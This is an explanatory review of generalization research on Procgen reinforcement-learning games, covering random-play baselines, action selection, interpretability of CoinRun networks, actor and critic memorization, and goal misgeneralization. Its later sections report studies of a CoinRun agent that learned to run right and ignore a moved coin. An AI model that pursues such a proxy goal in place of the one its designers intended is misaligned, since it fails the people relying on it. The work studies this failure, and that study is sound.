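The CoinRun agents missed the coin in about 43% of levels, both familiar and new, and had a generalization gap of 0.02. That gap alone would suggest almost perfect generalization, but the agents had not learned enough about their training levels for overfitting to show. Miner and Heist have almost the same gap, but on new levels the Miner agents scored five times as much as random play and the Heist agents scored slightly less than it.

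On unseen levels, the trained agents clearly beat random play in five of the eight games. In BigFish and BossFight they scored higher on average, but the results varied too much between runs to be conclusive. In Heist there was no detectable difference.

Beating random play is also a weak test. Random play gets the coin in 33% of CoinRun levels, but the agent that Cobbe and colleagues trained without visual input gets it in about half. Compared with that agent, Keshari's CoinRun agents, at 57%, gained little from visual input.

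### Sampled actions and most probable actions

The same trained network can score very differently depending on how the researcher turns its action probabilities into moves. With sampling, the agent draws each action at random according to those probabilities, as in training, while greedy selection always takes the most probable action. The two rules lead to nearly the same play if the network gives one action a probability of 99%, but Keshari's networks often spread their probabilities widely.

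| Game, unseen levels | Sampled actions | Most probable actions | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.72 | 3.57 | 3.28 |
| Miner | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Heist | 2.88 | 0.45 | 3.15 |
| FruitBot | 22.89 | 25.79 | −2.66 |
| BossFight | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.09 |

In CoinRun, always taking the most probable action instead of sampling reduced the score to about the level of random play. In Miner, the agent scored about five times as high as random play when it sampled its actions, but below random play in all six runs when it took the most probable one.

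One possible reason is that a greedy agent gets stuck. Procgen games are deterministic and these agents have no memory. If the most probable action in Miner is to push against something that won't move, the picture stays the same, so the agent chooses that action again until time runs out. An agent that samples will eventually try something else. Mohanty and colleagues report that one team in the 2020 competition saw greedy agents get stuck like this. The team also found that fully sampled actions were too random and led to early deaths. It made the most probable actions more likely without always choosing them, and scores improved in every game.

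Another possible reason is that several button combinations do the same thing. In Miner, three of the 15 move the robot left. If the network gives each of them a probability of 20% and gives "up" 25%, the robot has a 60% chance of going left under sampling but goes up under greedy selection. Keshari tested this by adding the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the largest. The Miner score fell slightly further, to 0.47, so split probabilities probably don't explain the reversal, although the test missed actions that are equivalent only in some situations.

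Greedy selection did better than sampling in FruitBot and BossFight. FruitBot scrolls continuously, which may make it harder to get stuck, and a random move can steer the robot into the wrong object. Therefore, no fixed correction can convert between greedy and sampled scores.

### Heist: a gap without generalization

In Heist, an agent scores 10 points for taking the gem and nothing otherwise. On new levels, Keshari's agents took the gem 29% of the time when they sampled their actions and 5% of the time when they always chose the most probable one. Random play succeeded 32% of the time. The agents had a generalization gap of 1.54 points, but there was no sign that what they had learned helped on new levels.

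The choice of levels can also produce part of a gap. Random play scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the unseen ones. Learning can't explain this difference of 0.39, since a random player doesn't learn. The difference could be due to chance, or the training levels could have been slightly easier.

Keshari then trained Heist agents for 25 million steps, with more copies of the game running at once. Their score on training levels rose from 4.42 to 6.94, well above random play, but their score on unseen levels was 3.00, still no better than random. The gap grew to 3.94 because the agents improved only on the levels they trained on.

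This can mislead researchers who compare methods by their gaps. After the longer training, the modified network's gap was about one point smaller than IMPALA-CNN's, a statistically significant difference. But both networks scored close to random play on new levels, so the smaller gap is weak evidence that the modified network generalizes better.

### What the criticism affects

Keshari also examined the published code of twelve earlier Procgen projects to see how they chose actions during testing. Eleven of the projects tested agents on unseen levels, and all eleven sampled the actions of their PPO-type agents. In nine of them, the test code didn't explicitly specify how to choose actions, so sampling came from a default or from the training procedure. Six projects, including the original Procgen study, also reported a running average collected during training, which mixes results from successive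 versions of the policy.

The audit did not show that any published result was wrong. Sampling actions on both training and test levels is a fair comparison, and it measures the policy that PPO trained. The Procgen code sampled its actions, so the sharp drops under greedy selection don't carry over to the published curves for different numbers of levels.

Keshari's agents were also much weaker than the ones that produced the curves. They trained for 8 million steps, one twenty-fifth as long, and without the reward scaling that Cobbe and colleagues used. Even at the same number of steps, they scored clearly below the published results for easy levels in CoinRun and BossFight. The CoinRun figures therefore come from an early stage of learning and don't show how much an agent could learn from 200 levels with more training.

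The Heist result is harder to attribute to short training because it persisted at 25 million steps. Keshari also notes that Cobbe and colleagues' curve for 200 easy levels ends near 2 points on unseen levels, which is also close to random play. But 200 levels are enough for some methods, since Zisselman and colleagues reached 74% on Heist with the same number.

Ordinary PPO can also learn Heist if it trains on enough levels. In the level-count experiment, the best scores on unseen Heist levels reached about 8 out of 10, even at the hard setting. Random play doesn't improve when the training set grows, so chance can't explain why scores on unseen levels rise with the number of training levels. The score from random play matters most for studies that train briefly on a few hundred levels and report only the generalization gap.

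## What networks trained on few and many levels detect

Test scores don't show which parts of the picture an agent relies on, so in *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues looked inside networks trained on CoinRun. They found that networks trained on many levels had internal signals that matched objects in the game, such as coins and buzzsaws. Networks trained on few levels had hardly any of these signals and seemed to use background details to judge how much of a familiar level was left.

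### Tracing a prediction back to objects

Hilton and colleagues trained their main network with PPO for about 2 billion steps on the original version of CoinRun. The trained network failed about one level in 200. It had only five convolutional layers, and they found that most object detection happened in the third.

That layer has 32 channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers, called activations, that record how strongly some pattern is present at each position in the picture. The researchers wanted to know which activations influenced the critic's prediction. Because the agent is rewarded only for getting the coin, this prediction is roughly the probability that it will complete the level, reduced slightly for delay.

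Attribution divides a prediction among the activations that produced it. The method Hilton and colleagues used, integrated gradients, scales all the layer's activations up together from zero to their actual values. Along the way, it measures how sensitive the prediction V is to each one:

attribution of activation i = aᵢ × (average of ∂V/∂aᵢ as the activations rise from 0 to a)

The attributions add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the prediction the network would make if every activation in the layer were zero. If the two predictions are 95% and 90%, the attributions sum to five percentage points, perhaps +8 from activations near a coin and −3 from activations near a saw.

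A single picture produces thousands of attributions, so the researchers grouped them. They sampled a few thousand pictures from the agent's play and applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers with a few recurring patterns. Each pattern, which the researchers call a feature, is a weighted combination of channels. Most features were close to a single channel.

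Hilton and colleagues looked at the patches of the sampled pictures where each feature was strongest to find out what it detects. One feature responded to coins, another to buzzsaws, another to enemies moving left, and another to anything moving right, whether an enemy or the player's character. Coins usually raised the critic's prediction, and enemies and buzzsaws usually lowered it.

The features also explained some of the network's mistakes. In one level, the prediction jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% when the network mistook the crouching character for a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to change what the agent did.

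### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

Hilton and colleagues tested whether the agent avoids buzzsaws using the feature that appears to detect them. They edited the weights of the fourth convolutional layer by hand so that it no longer received this feature, and changed nothing else. They did the same for left-moving enemies in a second copy of the network, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent failed, broken down by what killed it.

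| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made deaths from buzzsaws about 34 times as common and had no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. Removing the enemy feature also increased deaths from enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies change direction.

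This is stronger evidence than the attributions alone. The researchers had chosen the features for their influence on the critic, but the actor controls the character. The edit changed the agent's behaviour as expected from the buzzsaw feature's label, so the actor must use that feature too.

The last row of the table shows that the edited agent could still detect buzzsaws to some extent. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the unedited agent died on them in 32% of levels, so the edit did only about two-fifths as much damage. Editing more features produced at most about half the effect of invisible buzzsaws before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the method missed.

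### Interpretable features and the number of levels

Hilton and colleagues then trained two networks on each of seven training sets, which ranged from 100 to 100,000 levels, and extracted eight features from each network. Two researchers, who were not told how many levels each network had trained on, independently judged what share of its features were interpretable. They asked whether a feature consistently picked out the same kind of object, and whether its effect on the prediction made sense. A background object, for example, should have no effect.

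The table gives averages over the two networks and, for the features, over all four combinations of network and rater. All figures are percentages.

| Training levels | Success, training levels | Success, unseen levels | Interpretable features, average | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0 | 63.0 | 20 | 4–53 |
| 300 | 99.8 | 67.3 | 13 | 6–23 |
| 1,000 | 99.7 | 74.2 | 14 | 10–21 |
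| 3,000 | 99.6 | 90.1 | 35 | 24–45 |
| 10,000 | 99.4 | 97.5 | 68 | 54–90 |
| 30,000 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 85 | 75–90 |
| 100,000 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 84 | 70–96 |

Success on unseen levels rose steadily with the number of training levels, much as in the 2018 experiment. It rose by 11 points between 100 and 1,000 training levels, but interpretability didn't improve over that range. Both then rose steeply between 1,000 and 10,000.

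The ratings are rough, especially for small training sets. For one of the 100-level networks, one researcher rated 53% of the features interpretable and the other rated 9% interpretable. The raters also disagreed about whether interpretability rose or fell between 30,000 and 100,000 levels for one pair of networks. But every rating for 10,000 levels or more was higher than every rating for 100 to 3,000 levels, so disagreement between raters can't explain the overall rise.

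Hilton and colleagues pointed out two other flaws. The raters could partly guess the size of the training set, because the critic's prediction changed more smoothly over an episode when there were few levels. The researchers also stopped collecting ratings once they thought the trend was clear, which favors the trend they expected. They described the results as primarily illustrative.

### How a critic memorizes a level

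In the network trained on 100 levels, the critic's prediction rose smoothly from the start of a level to the end. Hilton and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had memorized how many steps remained. The features that drove the prediction detected irrelevant background objects.

The background can be useful to a critic because later rewards are discounted. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) explains this with two levels of the Procgen game Ninja. Both open with the same arrangement of ninja, bombs and platform, and the correct move in both is to go right, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. A PPO agent needed 24 steps to finish the black level and 50 to finish the blue one.

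With a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.999 per step, the correct predictions at the start are therefore about 9.76 and 9.51. The layout on screen doesn't show which level is longer. The actor doesn't need to tell the two levels apart, but the critic can get both predictions right only by associating black with the short level and blue with the long one, which doesn't help on a new level.

Raileanu and Fergus also followed a critic's prediction through a single Ninja level. The prediction rose almost in a straight line for an agent trained on 200 levels, as in Hilton and colleagues' 100-level network, but not for an agent trained on 10,000. In two other games, Plunder and Maze, they trained agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. As the number of levels grew, scores on unseen levels rose, but the critic's predictions on the training data became less accurate, presumably because the agents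 could no longer store the length of every level.

Adding levels doesn't reduce memorization at every scale, though. In *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Moon, Lee and Song (2022) measured stiffness, which compares the weight changes that would improve the critic's predictions for two different pictures. Stiffness is high if the changes point in the same direction, so that learning about one picture helps with the other, and negative if improving one prediction makes the other worse. Average stiffness fell as the number of training levels increased towards 200, and Moon and colleagues interpret this as a greater tendency to memorize.

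They suggest that this happens because total training time is fixed, so the critic gets less data from each level and has less to generalize from. The finding is compatible with the other two studies if 200 levels are still few enough to memorize. Adding levels may at first give the critic more separate facts to memorize, and only later make memorizing them impractical.

### The diversity hypothesis

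To explain their results, Hilton and colleagues proposed what they call the diversity hypothesis. It holds that a network usually develops interpretable features of a certain kind, such as detectors for whole objects, if the training levels vary enough in that respect, and only if they do.

The "only if" part follows from the earlier argument about memorization, because without diversity a general buzzsaw detector gives a network no advantage. Hilton and colleagues intend the "if" part more loosely, to mean that diversity is very often enough in practice. It can't be sufficient by itself, since training doesn't push a network to detect something that doesn't matter to the task.

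The level of abstraction matters because a generator can vary some things a lot and others very little. CoinRun rearranges objects between levels, but it draws them from a small stock of images and always applies the same few rules. The researchers found clear features only in the third layer, which locates objects. The earlier layers seemed to consist mostly of memorized colour combinations, and the later ones of mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher. The number of training levels therefore doesn't measure diversity in general, since 100,000 CoinRun levels are diverse in layout but not in artwork or rules.

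The researchers' attempts to extend the idea to artwork suggest that the hypothesis is too simple. They used feature visualization, which adjusts an image of random noise until it strongly activates part of the network. In networks trained on photographs, this often produces recognizable patterns. In the CoinRun network, it produced featureless clouds of colour beyond the first layer, even in the layer where other methods had found a coin detector. The lack of diversity in simple visual patterns seemed to make higher-level features harder to interpret too, which conflicts with the idea that each level of abstraction can be treated separately.

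Hilton and colleagues then added the missing diversity by retraining the network on a version of the game with randomly generated artwork. They also tried adding noise to the pictures, but the visualizations did not noticeably improve. They suggested that CoinRun requires little visual skill, so even with varied artwork, a network can rely on shortcuts such as recognizing a small cluster of pixels. Diversity may therefore help only if it makes the shortcuts fail. They called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

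### Memorization in the actor and the critic

The level-count experiment does not show how much of the memorization affects the agent's choices. Hilton and colleagues selected features by their influence on the critic, and identifying levels is useful to a critic in a way that it isn't to an actor. When the two share a network, it is hard to tell which one is responsible for a feature.

Garcin and colleagues trained PPO agents on the standard 200 easy levels of each of the sixteen Procgen games. As described above, when they gave the actor and critic separate networks, the actor's features carried less information about the training level and the critic's carried more. The table gives this result as a share of the information available in the pictures.

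| Features | Share of level information kept |
|---|---|
| Shared by actor and critic | 65.2% |
| Actor's own network | 52.3% |
| Critic's own network | 88.4% |

Garcin and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor can accept or reject each part based only on whether it is defective. The critic has to predict the total future reward, which depends on how many parts are left, a number that varies from level to level. An ideal critic would therefore keep information that the actor doesn't need, and might discard some that the actor needs.

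Separation also improved scores on training and unseen levels. The second network's extra weights don't explain the improvement, because a shared network with four times as many weights as the separated pair still did worse.

Raileanu and Fergus had obtained a similar result by changing what the actor's network learns. An actor trained alone tends to learn poorly, because the critic's task normally helps the shared network develop useful features. They therefore gave the actor a different helper task, predicting how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour, which depends less on the length of the level than future reward does. With PPO's score set at 100, their agents scored 131 on training levels and 162 on unseen ones. When they kept the separate critic but made the actor's network predict future reward instead, scores on unseen levels fell in the four games they tested.

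Memorization in these agents is thus concentrated in the critic, and part of it reaches the actor through shared features. Bertran and colleagues found a similar contrast in CoinRun when they trained separate policies on different subsets of 500 levels. The parts of the network that chose actions had very similar weights across subsets, while the parts that predicted reward differed more.

But the actor memorizes too. Even with its own network, it kept about half of the available information about the level. Not all of this information is harmful, since even an ideal player's features usually carry some. But the speedrunning that Bertran and colleagues observed comes from the actor's choices, and so does the failure of Hilton and colleagues' agents trained on 100 levels, which failed on more than a third of new levels.

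An actor that keeps more information about the level can still generalize better. Garcin and colleagues also tested phasic policy gradient (PPG), a variant of PPO that periodically trains the actor's features to predict reward from a large store of recent play. With separate networks, PPG's actor kept 75.5% of the level information, far more than PPO's, yet PPG scored higher on unseen levels. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the size and variety of the stored play, which let the actor learn facts about future reward that hold across levels. The benefit of learning such facts can apparently outweigh the harm from extra memorization.

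### A coin detector in an agent that ignores the coin

Hilton and colleagues' main network had a clear coin feature, and coins raised its critic's prediction. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) tested whether the agent was trying to get the coin by running the published network on levels with the coin in a random place. Even so, the agent ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it, and carried on to the right-hand end.

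The original article contains a hint of how this can happen. In CoinRun, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, and none of the generator's 100,000 layouts separates them. Suppose the prediction should rise by two percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add one point for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. The result is nearly the same, so training does little to determine how much the network adds or subtracts for each object.

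When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same attribution tools to levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer raised the prediction. No single feature picked out coins any more, and several responded to coins mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. In a comment on their post, Jacob Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but questioned what the attributions showed. The coin's position was not the only change, because the altered levels came from the Procgen version of the game, which lacks the velocity squares that the network had trained with. The two researchers had also regrouped the features using the altered levels, so the old coin feature could still have had some influence, but too little for the method to select it. Langosco and colleagues later measured the effect in their own agents and found that the coin made no discernible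 difference to the critic's prediction.

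## Agents trained with the coin always at the right end

The 2020 network that ran past the coin came from someone else's training run. For *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained their own agents to find out what an agent learns when the coin is always at the right end. The agents learned to cross unfamiliar levels and go right, and they generally ignored a coin placed anywhere else. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues published an expanded version, which added tests of what the agents had learned and a formal definition. It also introduced the term "goal misgeneralization" for what the researchers had first called an objective robustness failure.

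### The demonstration

Koch and colleagues used PPO to train an IMPALA-CNN without memory on 100,000 levels at Procgen's hard setting. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. Training ran for 200 million steps and took about 30 hours of GPU time.

The agent then played newly generated levels with the coin in a random place that the character could reach. It still avoided obstacles and went to the right-hand end. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and carried on.

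The researchers counted capability failures separately from attempts where the agent reached the end without the coin. In conference slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrate a capability failure by changing the contrast of the image the agent receives.

A separate group saw the same behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization*, a web page that accompanies a 2022 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, has videos of an agent trained with the coin only at the end of the level. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent still dodges monsters on its way to the end, and the episode times out with no reward.

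### Why more levels would not have helped

Koch and colleagues trained their agent on at least ten times as many levels as most Procgen games require for generalization, but the coin was at the right-hand end in every level. Another million levels from the same generator would have given the agent no reason to prefer the coin to the right-hand end, but randomizing the coin's position in only 2% of the training levels largely corrected the behaviour.

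In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues mapped where in the picture their coin feature responded, and the left half of the map was mostly blank. Under the default rules, the view is centred on the character and the coin is at the far right, so during training the agent never sees a coin in the left half of the picture and never has to turn back for one.

Koch and colleagues name two preconditions for this kind of failure:

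- The training levels must be diverse enough for the agent to learn skills that survive a change of environment.
- Some proxy must roughly track the true reward during training.

The failure then appears in a new environment where the proxy no longer matches the reward. An agent trained on only 100 levels doesn't meet the first precondition, and many of its failures with the coin moved would be capability failures. Varied layouts therefore help make goal misgeneralization possible, because they produce an agent competent enough to reach the right end of the level when the coin is elsewhere.

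Koch and colleagues consider both conditions easy to meet, since almost every realistic task needs varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. But an agent trained under both conditions could still learn to seek the coin, so the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to settle on some solutions rather than others. The researchers suspect that the CoinRun agent learned to go right because doing so is simple in terms of actions, since the agent only has to move as far right as possible.

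*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post about the CoinRun result, suggests why simplicity might matter. Encoding "go to the end of the level" probably takes fewer of a network's weights than encoding "pick up the coin and go to the end". The remaining weights can then vary freely, so more of the possible networks pursue the simpler goal, and training is more likely to arrive at one of them. The post presents this as an intuition, and its writers had not tested it.

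Koch and colleagues accept that the agent could not distinguish the coin from the end of the level during training, so it may seem unfair to fault it for confusing them. They reply that this is what makes the problem hard. They expect complex, realistic environments to contain proxies that correlate with the reward just as reliably until conditions change.

### How often an agent touches a coin it ignores

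The agent's success rate on the altered levels is hard to interpret by itself because a randomly placed coin often lies on the route to the end of the level. An agent that ignores the coin can therefore collect it in more than half of the levels.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the training on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. It compared the agent with a routine that ignores the screen and switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and pressing right and down together.

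| Player | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Routine that only moves right | 55.50% |
| Trained agent | 59.13% |
| Agent retrained to seek the coin | 71.70% |

The retrained agent in the last row learned from a reward function proposed by Armstrong and colleagues' own algorithm, which had examined pictures from the altered levels. The algorithm produced two candidates, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end, and a person chose between them. Even this agent missed the coin in 28% of levels, so the comparison scores are about 72% for seeking the coin and about 56% for ignoring it. The trained agent's 59% is much closer to the score for ignoring the coin.

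Over 50,000 levels, the trained agent still beat the routine by 3.63 percentage points, a gap too large to be due to chance. Armstrong and colleagues find it plausible that the agent survives longer by avoiding monsters and lava and gets stuck less often, so it travels further and passes more coins. When they watched it play, it moved past coins without trying to get them. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

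Langosco and colleagues used a different comparison, the invisible-coin baseline, which is how often an agent touches the coin by accident when the coin is in the level but not shown in the image. The agent can still see saws and enemies, so the comparison is not between a skilled player and an unskilled one. If an agent touches visible coins in 60% of levels and invisible ones in 57%, at most three percentage points of its success could come from seeing the coin.

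Their agents touched the coin somewhat more often than this baseline. Better survival is a less convincing explanation here. The coin may attract the agent slightly, though not enough to make it change course, or an unfamiliar object in the middle of the level may disturb the agent's movements. jbkjr and Langosco had found features in the 2020 network that responded to misplaced coins as well as to saws or coloured ground, so a coin might trigger a jump meant for something else. The success rate alone isn't enough to tell these two explanations apart.

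The percentages from the two studies aren't directly comparable. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the one in the 2022 paper, and one of that paper's authors confirmed to them that the two groups had used different baselines.

### What the critic and the actor had learned

Moving the coin showed that the agent was not seeking it, but the agent's goal could still have been to go right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* notes that these two goals could lead to different behavior if the agent didn't start at the left edge, or if the level didn't end at the right.

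The first evidence came from the critic's prediction, which jbkjr and Langosco tracked during one attempt at a level with a moved coin. The prediction rose much more when the agent was about to reach the far wall than when the coin appeared, and they weren't certain that it responded to the coin at all.

The researchers also mapped how sensitive the critic's prediction was to each pixel. The end wall stood out on both ordinary and altered levels, while the coin, enemies and saws did so only occasionally. But these maps are hard to interpret, because in some of them a buzzsaw appeared to raise the prediction. They also could not rule out that the coin had a smaller influence.

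Langosco and colleagues removed the coin from 950 images and compared the critic's predictions with and without it. The predictions hardly changed. The end wall had the largest effect on them, so the critic had apparently learned to predict reward from the wall.

The agent's critic gave its highest value to the end wall. If the actor had learned the same proxy, it should have stopped there. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the actor walked through it in all 114 trials. Because the trials were independent, the true rate of stopping is probably below 3%. "Go right" therefore describes the actor better than "go to the wall".

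This mismatch is possible because the critic guides the actor only during training. In training, the wall always blocked the way and touching the coin beside it ended the episode, so the agent never saw what lay beyond the wall, and PPO had no chance to correct an actor that would keep going. The test situation is therefore also unfamiliar to the agent, and going right may just be the network's default behavior there.

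Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found further signs that the coin has little effect on the actor. They trained a PPO agent with the coin at the right end, then let it ask for help on levels where the coin had been moved. The help came from a second agent trained on such levels. In one set of tests, the first agent asked for help whenever its action probabilities were unusually uncertain compared with those on ordinary levels.

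The agent rarely asked for help when it met a coin in the middle of a level, although it had never seen one there in training. It asked most often at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin. The actor became noticeably less sure of what to do when it reached an end wall with no coin beside it, but not when it met a misplaced coin.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a separate network to decide when to call the helper. One version received the game image, and the other received the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer. The table shows how often each version called the helper.

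| Input to the deciding network | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game picture | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

When the deciding network was given the picture, it learned to ask for help only when there was a coin. It asked more often when there was no coin if it was given the agent's internal features, mainly near ledges. Coins were often on ledges, so asking there is a good strategy for a network that has no information about coins. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin. The evidence is indirect because the deciding network might have failed to use coin information in the features, though that information would have helped it a great deal.

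### Why the 2020 network had a coin feature

The network in *Understanding RL Vision* had a feature that picked out coins, and coins usually raised its critic's prediction. That seems to conflict with the 950-image test. The two results concern different agents, however, and the studies differ in several ways:

| | 2020 network | Langosco and colleagues' agents |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Original CoinRun, with velocity squares | Procgen version, without them |
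| Training | About 2 billion steps | 200 million steps |
| Network | Five convolutional layers, no residual connections | Deeper IMPALA-CNN with residual connections |
| Test of the critic | Attribution on ordinary levels | Removing the coin from the picture |

The different methods may explain much of the contrast. Attribution on ordinary levels can't reliably separate the coin's effect from the end wall's. Removing the coin measures its effect on the prediction more directly.

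The coin feature also responded strongly to the white velocity square that marks a character running right at full speed, so its label is too narrow. The Procgen version has no such square, so an agent trained on it couldn't have learned the same combination of signals.

Longer training might also have let the 2020 critic learn to use the coin as well as the wall. Hilton and colleagues chose a shallower network partly because its object detectors were in a single layer, which made them easier to find. A deeper network could spread the same information over several layers. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which of them matter.

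Trinh and colleagues may have found no trace of the coin because they examined the layer just before the action, while the 2020 coin-detecting feature was in the third of five convolutional layers. A network could detect a coin in an earlier layer and discard the information before choosing an action. The 2020 agent's behaviour fits this explanation, since it had a coin detector and still ran past misplaced coins.

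### Defining goal misgeneralization by how well a goal explains behaviour

To call the failure a wrong goal, the researchers needed a way to tell an agent with a goal from one acting aimlessly. In the 2021 version, Koch and colleagues relied on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. On this view, a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it does. They wrote that a more rigorous definition would be desirable, and the 2022 version included one based on *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018).

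Orseau and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory, the record of what a system observed and did. In the first, the system is a device that follows a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". In the second, it is an agent that chooses actions to achieve a goal and sometimes makes mistakes. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

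P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

Here τ is the trajectory, p_agt(τ) is the probability of its actions if the system is an agent, and p_dev(τ) is their probability if the system is a device.

To calculate p_agt, the observer considers each possible goal R and works out the best actions for it in every position. The observer assumes that the system takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Multiplying the probabilities of all the actions in the trajectory gives p_ε(τ | R). The observer then averages over every error rate ε from 0 to 1, and over the goals with prior weights η(R):

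p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η(R) ∫₀¹ p_ε(τ | R) dε

The device explanation similarly averages over possible rules. In one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, a triangle in a grid heads straight for a magenta balloon. The agent explanation makes this trajectory about 940 times as probable as the device explanation does. When the triangle runs in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation makes the trajectory more probable by a factor of hundreds of millions, because a short rule predicts every turn and the goal of reaching a balloon doesn't explain them.

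Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by two conditions. The policy must get low reward in the test environment, and the agent explanation must fit its trajectories there better, on average, than the device explanation. An agent that gets low reward because it moves at random meets only the first condition.

They checked the definition on artificial trajectories in a 20 × 20 grid. To imitate goal misgeneralization, they drew the shortest path from a random square to a fixed square that was not the intended goal. To imitate a capability failure, they drew a path that started at a random square and moved at random for 50 steps, as an agent might if it knew only one route and started away from it. If the path crossed that route, it followed the route to the end.

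Every accessible square was a possible goal, and the possible devices reacted only to the type of cell in front of them. The agent explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for the trajectories that imitated goal misgeneralization and 0.0674 for those that imitated capability failure.

This shows that the definition can separate two clear cases, but the researchers built the trajectories to be clear. They could also work out the best action from every square of the small grid, which is much harder to do in CoinRun. The result depends, too, on which goals and devices the observer considers. For example, a device with its own position as input could follow a rule such as "from this square, go up" and would explain a route to a fixed square much better than a device with only the next cell as input. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the probability subjective.

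### Whether going right counts as a goal

A sceptic could object that calling what the CoinRun agent learned a "goal" overstates it. PPO strengthens actions that come before a reward, and in these levels the agent pressed right before nearly every reward. It may have learned only reflexes for moving right and jumping over hazards, without representing a destination or planning how to reach one.

Koch and colleagues reply that their notion of a goal is behavioural and doesn't require the agent to represent the goal explicitly. In the 2022 version, they also make clear that the experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a trained network searches for actions that serve its own objective. They can therefore accept the sceptic's account of the mechanism and still call the pattern of behaviour a "goal".

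A system that does no search can still be an agent in Orseau and colleagues' sense. Their example is AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go at a high level without looking ahead. A full mechanical description of the network would be a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "heat when it is too cold" and the goal-based description "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple.

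The trained agent does more than move right, because it also times its jumps to the saws, enemies and chasms of levels it has never seen. A list of reactions that covered all this would be long, and "get to the right-hand end alive" predicts most of it. The sceptic can point to a system that follows walls, which Orseau and colleagues classify as a device even though an observer might say that it wants to avoid the walls. "Always go right" is just as short a rule, but it only describes the routine Armstrong and colleagues used for comparison.

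*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a policy that was a reflex, trained in a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The policy was a small decision tree, so the researchers could read its rules. It had learned only to keep an empty space on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and not to step into lava.

When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They call this goal misgeneralization, but by Langosco and colleagues' definition it looks more like a capability failure, because the agent no longer reached anywhere in particular, whereas the CoinRun agent kept reaching the end of new levels.

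A later measure, from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), treats simple reflexes differently. It also starts from Dennett, but scores a system by how much better a goal predicts its choices than random guessing does. In the paper's example, a mouse chooses between left and right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the maximum for one choice between two options. One that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19.

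Suppose the mouse always goes right. Its score for "get the cheese" is 0, because the cheese's position does not help predict its choice, and its score for "go right" is 0.69. If the cheese is always on the right, both scores are 0.69. This is the same problem as in CoinRun, since the measure identifies the proxy only if the cheese sometimes moves.

But this measure compares the goal with random choice, so it gives the simplest possible reflex the maximum score. Orseau and colleagues compare the goal with a mechanical rule, so their method could class the same mouse as a device. Whether the mouse has a goal then depends on which alternative explanation the observer chooses.

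Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure can avoid such choices. They ask how an observer could tell a goal from the same goal with an extra condition. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. In their view, a score for goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Looking inside the system doesn't remove the difficulty, they argue, because the observer still has to decide which internal states count as a goal.

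Their argument applies to "go right" as much as to "get the coin", since the agent might go right only while it sees solid ground, or only until time runs out. But the agent still passes coins it could collect, and some descriptions of its behavior are still better than others. "Go to the wall" and "go right" both fitted all 100,000 training levels, but only "go right" correctly predicted what the actor would do when it could walk through the wall.

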